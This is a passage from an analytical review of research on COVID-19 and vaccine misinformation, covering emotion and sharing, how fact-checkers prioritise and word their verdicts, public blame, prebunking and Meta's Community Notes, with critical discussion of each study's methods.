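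A small effect per person could still matter if enough people saw the content, and the most widely seen content was mostly not outright false. In a study published in *Science*, Jennifer Allen and her co-authors estimated how 13,206 vaccine-related links had affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million US Facebook users. They measured how persuasive such links were in experiments with 18,725 people, then factored in how many users had seen them. Allen (2025) reports in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* that content that encouraged scepticism but that fact-checkers had not flagged had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation. MIT Sloan (2024) explains that each unflagged item was less persuasive, but far more people saw this content, and much of it came from mainstream news sources.

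Cha's group asked only about claims it had classed as false, so its survey would have missed alarming but accurate stories about vaccines. People who had seen the microchip rumour had probably also seen more of these stories, and some of the stories' effect would appear in the regression as an effect of the rumour.

### Anger, belief and sharing

To find out why people share false claims, Han and colleagues surveyed 513 South Korean adults between 9 and 13 April 2020, just before a general election. They recruited from an online panel of about 20,000 people and took extra participants from the area around Daegu, where the outbreak was worst. Participants first rated their anger and fear about the outbreak from 1 to 6. They then said whether each of 12 false claims was "scientifically credible" and whether they would share it. On average, they rated 2.9 of the claims credible and said they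 would share 2.5.

The researchers proposed that anger leads people to believe false claims, and that this belief leads them to share the claims. Earlier research suggests that anxious people tend to look for more information before they act, while angry people act quickly and prefer information that supports what they already think. Angry people might therefore accept a false claim too readily, then share it because they believe it.

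The results partly fit this account. Anger was associated with greater belief in false claims mainly among conservatives, while fear showed no such pattern. Each additional false claim a person believed was associated with a willingness to share 0.87 more.

Ideology ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely liberal), so the interaction of -0.12 means that the link between anger and belief weakened with each step towards the liberal end. For example, one extra point of anger would go with an increase in believed claims that was 0.48 larger for someone at 2 on the scale than for someone at 6. The indirect effect of -0.11 is the corresponding change in the path from anger through belief to sharing, so its negative sign does not mean that anger reduced sharing.

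The evidence that anger matters more than fear is weak. In the supplemental appendix, Han and colleagues report that belief has a correlation of 0.10 with anger and 0.11 with fear, so each emotion alone accounts for only about 1% of the variation in belief. Age (0.17) and education (-0.14) are more strongly correlated with belief. The case for anger depends on its interaction with ideology, which was statistically significant (p = 0.036), while the interaction between fear and ideology was not. That does not by itself show that the two interactions differ, and Han and colleagues do not report a direct comparison.

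The study also measured each emotion with only one question, because answers to the two planned questions did not agree well enough. Only 8.92% of the people invited took part. The very strong correlation between belief and sharing (0.80) may be partly due to the survey format, because participants judged the same 12 claims twice in a row and may have wanted to be consistent. People who say in a survey that they would share a claim also may not actually post it.

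Han and colleagues also argue that South Korea handled public anger well. They say its detailed guidance on masks, handwashing and distancing gave angry people something useful to do, while strict lockdowns elsewhere provoked protests. However, they surveyed only one country, once, and did not measure how its policies affected anger.

### Later research on anger

Newer studies support the link between anger and sharing, but give less support to the idea that anger increases sharing by making people more likely to believe a claim. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million Facebook links and about 44,500 tweets, all from the United States. They studied moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at something a person considers wrong. Links from unreliable sources provoked more outrage than links from trustworthy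 ones, and posts that provoked outrage were shared more, whichever kind of source they came from.

They also ran two experiments with headlines that fact-checkers had individually rated true or false. In one, 730 people were more willing to share headlines that provoked more outrage, and the effect was equally strong for true and false headlines. In the other, 745 people judged whether headlines were accurate, and outrage did not significantly affect how well they told true from false. The estimate was imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible.

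These results do not rule out the Korean study's explanation. Outrage could raise the credibility of true and false headlines equally without changing how well people tell them apart. Han and colleagues used only false claims, so they could not tell whether angry people were worse at spotting falsehoods or more likely to accept any claim. In addition, McLoughlin and colleagues studied outrage provoked by the headlines themselves, while the Korean participants rated their anger about the outbreak before seeing any claims.

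Experiments in China come closer to the Korean setting. *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources* (Dolan, 2026) describes three by Jiang, Yu, Guo and Peng, published in *Cognition and Emotion*. In one, 116 students read false headlines about moral violations. Those prompted to focus on their anger were more willing to share headlines from unreliable sources than those prompted to focus on disgust or given a neutral prompt.

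In another experiment, 63 students wrote about a memory that made them very angry and then decided whether to share unrelated headlines. The researchers used a mathematical model of the students' choices and response times to estimate how much evidence they needed before deciding. Anger reduced the amount they needed, so they decided faster and less cautiously, but it did not change how well they distinguished true headlines from false ones. The samples were small, and the researchers again measured willingness to share instead of real posts. But because they manipulated anger directly, this is better evidence of cause than a single survey.

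People sometimes share a claim even though they recognise it as false, which is the starting point of *Moral deliberation reduces people's intentions to share headlines* (2026). Anger does not always accompany belief. In *Emotions in misinformation studies* (2024), participants who felt angrier had often recognised the misinformation as such. Those participants were mostly educated and left-leaning, so this agrees with the Korean finding that anger went with belief mainly among conservatives.

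According to the review *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, Ali and colleagues found that fear tended to make people who were already sceptical of vaccines share false anti-vaccine information. Anger tended to have the same effect on people who were neither sceptical nor supportive of vaccines.

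## Which fact-checks to make, how to word them and who should act

Fact-checkers can answer only a fraction of the rumours in circulation. Cha's group proposed a formula for choosing which ones to check, ran an experiment on how the wording of a verdict affects readers, and surveyed Americans about who is to blame for misinformation.

### The blind belief score

Singh and colleagues argue that fact-checkers should start with claims that many people have seen and many find believable. Their "blind belief" score is a rough estimate of the share of people who believe a claim and have seen no fact-check of it:

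(share who have seen the claim − share who have seen a fact-check) × share who find the claim believable

Suppose 60% of people have seen one claim, 20% have seen a fact-check of it, and 10% find it believable. Its score is the 40% who have seen it without a fact-check multiplied by the 10% who find it believable, or 4%. Now suppose 55% have seen a second claim, 20% have seen a fact-check of it, and 30% find it believable. Its score is 35% × 30%, or 10.5%, so fact-checkers should deal with it first, even though slightly fewer people have seen it.

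In the 40-country survey, the claim about malaria and HIV drugs had the highest score, followed by the three vaccine claims. The weather claim came sixth, although it was the second most widely seen, and the 5G claim came ninth. The gap between exposure to the claim and exposure to fact-checks was slightly wider for weather (36.8 percentage points) than for the drugs (35.6). The drugs claim ranked higher only because more people found it believable.

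Singh and colleagues compared this ranking with the fact-checks people had seen. The drugs claim was at the top of both lists. But few people had seen official statements about the vaccine claims, and more had seen statements about the weather and sunbathing than those claims' scores would justify.

The formula assumes that a fact-check removes belief completely. That is unlikely, because the group itself found only a weak link between seeing fact-checks and considering claims less believable (0.010 points per fact-check).

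This assumption can change the ranking. Suppose 20% of people find each of two claims believable. The first claim has reached 80% of people and its fact-check 50%, so it scores 6%. The second has reached 50% and its fact-check 10%, so it scores 8% and ranks first. If fact-checks changed nobody's mind, the scores would be 16% and 10%, and the order would reverse. The formula ranks these two claims correctly only if a fact-check changes the minds of more than three-quarters of the believers who see it. Fact-checkers could improve the score by multiplying the fact-check's reach by an experimental estimate of how often corrections work.

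The score also doesn't measure consequences, so someone who wrongly trusts a hot-air dryer counts the same as someone who refuses a vaccine. Singh and colleagues suggest that the 5G claim may do limited harm because so few people find it believable, but even a few believers can set fire to a phone mast.

### Measuring persuasion instead of belief

In their Facebook study, Allen, Watts and Rand multiplied exposure by persuasive effect, which is how much seeing a headline changes a person's intention to get vaccinated. They tested headlines from 130 stories and used the results to predict the effect of the other links. They measured exposure with Facebook's own viewing figures, which are more reliable than people's memories. According to MIT Sloan, the best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health.

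According to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, the study estimated that unflagged sceptical links lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per user and links flagged as false lowered them by 0.05 points, a 46-fold difference. Flagged links received 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. A single *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, received more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined.

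The blind belief score could not have picked out that story, because it ranks only claims that someone has already listed as false. A fact-checker could not have marked the headline false either, since the doctor had died and officials were investigating. The headline was misleading because it implied that the vaccine had killed him. For vaccines, measuring persuasion is therefore the better way to decide what needs an answer, but it is much slower and more expensive than a poll and requires data that platforms rarely share. A small team in the first weeks of an outbreak could still use the blind belief score for a quick first ranking.

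### How people read an uncertain verdict

Many claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false when fact-checkers first look at them. In *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, Park, Park and colleagues (2021) tested how readers respond to verdicts on such claims. They used ten claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated unproven, including that coffee protects against the Zika virus and that Marilyn Monroe had an IQ of 168. None concerned COVID-19, because they ran the experiment in 2019. The participants were 11,145 Americans aged 18 to 36, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay.

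Each participant rated a claim from -2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true), was randomly assigned to one of six conditions, and then rated the claim again. One group saw no verdict. The others saw "Mostly True", "Mostly False" or one of three intermediate verdicts, with a small chart of how fact-checkers had supposedly voted:

- **Mixed Evidence:** the votes covered the full range from true to false.
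- **Divided Evidence:** the votes were split between the two extremes.
- **Lack of Evidence:** the fact-checkers did not have enough information to judge.

The researchers had generated all the verdicts at random, and told participants so at the end.

People who saw the verdict "Lack of Evidence" rated claims 0.21 points lower on average than people who saw no verdict, which was close to the effect of "Mostly False". "Mixed Evidence" and "Divided Evidence" made no clear difference. Park and colleagues conclude that people tolerate disagreement among experts but lean towards disbelief when information is missing.

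Park and colleagues call this a bias, but it can be a reasonable inference. If fact-checkers look for evidence that grape juice prevents stomach flu and find none, the claim becomes less likely to be true. The inference is much weaker at the start of an epidemic, when evidence may be missing because nobody has had time to collect it. Some readers who saw "Lack of Evidence" beside the malaria drugs in March 2020 would have taken it to mean that the drugs did not work. Park and colleagues suggest interim labels such as "Emerging Issues", which they did not test. A label could also say that trials are under way and when to expect results.

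The researchers also suggest that conservatives reacted more strongly to "Lack of Evidence". Their ratings fell by 0.28 points, compared with 0.18 for liberals. But the drop among liberals was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the researchers report no direct test of the difference between the two groups.

### Did doubters resist correction?

When a verdict contradicted their initial view of a claim, doubters changed their views less than believers did. Compared with their counterparts who saw no verdict, doubters who saw "Mostly True" shifted 0.59 points further towards belief, and believers who saw "Mostly False" shifted 0.82 points further towards disbelief. Park and colleagues infer that wrongly labelling a true claim as false may be harder to undo than the opposite mistake.

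But the doubters also held stronger views to begin with. Among people who leaned towards "false", 52% had chosen "definitely false", while only 20% of those who leaned towards "true" had chosen "definitely true". Doubters may have moved less because they were more certain, rather than because they leaned towards "false".

In the article's table of ratings before and after, 79% of people who started at "definitely false" gave the same rating again, compared with 56% of those who started at "definitely true". This fits the researchers' explanation, but the table combines all six conditions, and more of the verdicts pushed ratings down than up, so believers had more reason to change their ratings. Comparing equally certain doubters and believers who saw verdicts contradicting their initial ratings would show whether the explanation is right.

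Park and colleagues also report that fact-checks made people's views less extreme, whatever the verdict. But the same shift occurred among people who saw no verdict, which suggests regression to the mean. Ratings vary partly by chance, and someone who has chosen the highest rating can only stay there or move down, so a group selected for its high ratings will tend to score lower the second time even if nobody has changed their mind.

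Regression to the mean does not fully explain the shift, because on its own it should have moved about as many people into the extreme ratings as out of them. Instead, 828 people left the two extremes and 484 entered them, so the share with extreme ratings fell from 33% to 30%. Answering the same question twice may have made some people more cautious. To show that fact-checks moderate opinion, the researchers would need to find a larger drift toward the middle among people who saw a verdict than among those who did not, but "Mixed Evidence" had much the same result as no verdict.

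### Whom the public blames

In *People Expect Joint Accountability for Online Misinformation*, Lima, Han and Cha (2021) asked 496 US adults who was responsible for creating false information online, for spreading it, and for failing to prevent its spread. For each question, participants could choose as many as they liked from a list of nine groups.

| Question | Blamed most | Blamed moderately |
|---|---|---|
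| Who creates it? | Social media users, conspiracy theorists, interest groups | Politicians, news media, foreign institutions, the general public, social media companies |
| Who spreads it? | Social media users | Most of the other groups, fairly evenly |
| Who fails to prevent it? | Social media companies, news media | National institutions, social media users, politicians |

Democrats and Republicans chose much the same groups. *Others Are to Blame* (Lima, Han and Cha, 2022), which combines studies of 99 and 496 people, nevertheless reports substantial polarisation, because people blamed their political opponents. The two findings are compatible, since a Democrat and a Republican can both tick "politicians" while thinking of different ones. In the 2021 article, the few people who added their own answer mostly named a political side, such as "Liberals" or "Republicans".

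The 2022 article also found that people blamed other users and did not seem to see themselves as part of the problem. *Americans agree misinformation is a problem, poll shows* (Seitz and Fingerhut, 2021) reported a similar result from a larger poll. Most Americans thought that social media companies and their users deserved a good deal of the blame, but few were very concerned about their own part in it.

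Lima and colleagues conclude that users, platforms, news organisations and governments should share responsibility. They also want to change advertising systems that make false stories profitable. Their surveys can help judge which policies the public might accept, but whom people blame is a poor guide to who can solve the problem. The researchers warn that following public opinion might be unproductive. All their participants lived in the United States, so the results may not apply in the countries where the group most wanted platforms to act.

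### Correcting claims early

The group's main advice was to publish corrections before a rumour arrives, and to prioritise poorer countries when resources are short. Singh and colleagues also wanted platforms to ask users which claims seemed believable, and urged more platforms to ban misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Han and colleagues, who ran the Korean anger survey, recommended giving angry people practical guidance.

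*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises research showing that fact-checks and warning labels reduce belief in false stories, but often only modestly. People often keep reasoning from a false claim even after a well-designed correction. A correction that reaches people before the false claim might avoid this problem.

Most recent research on early intervention concerns "prebunking", which is broader than the group's campaign. It often teaches people to recognise the techniques of misinformation, such as emotional manipulation, instead of telling them that a particular claim is false. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that this kind of training helped people tell true from false without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which people learned to spot emotional manipulation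 but became better at judging truth only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

A newer experiment is more encouraging about teaching people the techniques used in misinformation. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) randomly assigned about 750 US adults to five conditions in July 2026, two of which explained the strategies behind misinformation. The explanations improved participants' judgement without making them more cynical. More people dropped out of those two conditions (15%, against 8% in the others), but allowing for this did not reverse the direction of either main result.

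Facts Before Rumors had an advantage over general prebunking because the group knew from the Chinese lists which claims to expect. But according to *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025), prebunking works best just before people meet the misinformation, and its effect may fade after a long delay. A campaign that sends corrections weeks before a rumour arrives would probably have to repeat them.

An early correction can also introduce people to a rumour they would otherwise not have heard. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) describes the choice between correcting a claim and ignoring it as an open problem. The risk of spreading a rumour is a reason to correct early only when a claim has already spread in several countries or would be dangerous if it did. The group's proposed polls carry a similar risk, because asking users whether a claim is believable also shows them the claim.

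The advice to favour poorer countries is sound for home remedies, which respondents there had seen more often, but weaker for vaccine rumours, which were about as common in rich countries as in poorer ones.

### Platforms after 2025

Singh and colleagues expected platforms to do much of this work, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since moved away from professional fact-checking. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) note in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* that since April 2025 Meta has used third-party fact-checkers only outside the United States. Within the United States, it began testing Community Notes, a system X already used. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

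Meta said that people saw its fact-checkers as politically biased. The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that warnings can still work when people perceive bias. They showed 216 Americans false political headlines, some with warnings from a fact-checker labelled left-leaning or right-leaning. Both kinds of warning reduced belief, and neither backfired. The sample was small and the headlines were political, so the results may differ for health claims.

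Notes can work once they appear, but estimates of their effect conflict. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that attaching a note reduced later growth in reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes two analyses by the same researchers. One found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, and the other found no effect on engagement.

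The larger problem is delay. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts on X. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and voting took another 7.2 hours. Almost 88% of the notes never received enough votes for a verdict, so the public never saw them. This approach is nearly the opposite of what Cha's group recommended, since no one can write a note until someone has posted the claim.

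The type of rumour may matter too. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a study in which notes worked best against rumours that people would like to be true, while links to related news articles worked better against frightening ones. Notes would therefore suit the rumour that garlic cures COVID-19 better than the rumour that vaccines contain microchips. Notes may also conflict with the group's advice on anger, because *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that they lead users to post angrier and more disgusted replies to misleading posts.

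Meta's own figures are little help in judging how well Community Notes works. Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that the company counts 1.4 million US contributors but only about 50,000 published notes after a year and a half. More than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026, but that number doesn't measure how many false posts went without one. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes covered just 3% of the Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

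In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. Loupia (2026), in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, reports that the public cannot see the notes during the test and that professional fact-checking continues there for now. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has asked it to keep fact-checkers alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The findings of Cha's group support the board's position. In Nicaragua, more than 90% of survey respondents had seen the claim about gargling with salt water, and health rumours that familiar need a faster response than volunteers on X have managed.

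### Is the alarm exaggerated?

Some researchers think people worry too much about misinformation. For *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) surveyed about 600 people in the UK and 600 in the US. They found that 77% of participants thought others were more vulnerable to misinformation than they were themselves. The wider a person judged this gap to be, the more dangerous they considered misinformation (correlations of 0.28 in the UK and 0.30 in the US). Lima and colleagues similarly found a tendency to blame other users.

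These surveys help explain why people worry, but they don't show whether the worry is justified. To judge that, Altay and Acerbi rely on other research, which suggests that people are fairly good at recognising false news and mostly avoid unreliable sources. Most respondents in the research by Cha's group did not find the false claims believable, which lends this some support.

However, Altay and Acerbi accept that alarm is justified in countries where misinformation is common, and much of their reassuring evidence comes from Western democracies. People in poorer countries also generally found the false claims the group studied more believable. The objection is therefore weakest in the kind of country that Singh and colleagues wanted platforms to put first.

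For vaccines in the United States, the Facebook study supports part of the objection. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false probably did little to reduce vaccination, although their small reach may partly reflect moderation already under way. Misleading coverage as a whole may have had a larger effect. In an exploratory analysis that MIT Sloan describes, as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the unflagged sceptical content.

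Alarm about misinformation can also do harm. Altay and Acerbi cite experiments in which reading about fake news lowered people's trust in the media and their belief in true stories. Health authorities can reduce this risk by correcting particular claims, as Facts Before Rumors did, instead of issuing general warnings about online misinformation.
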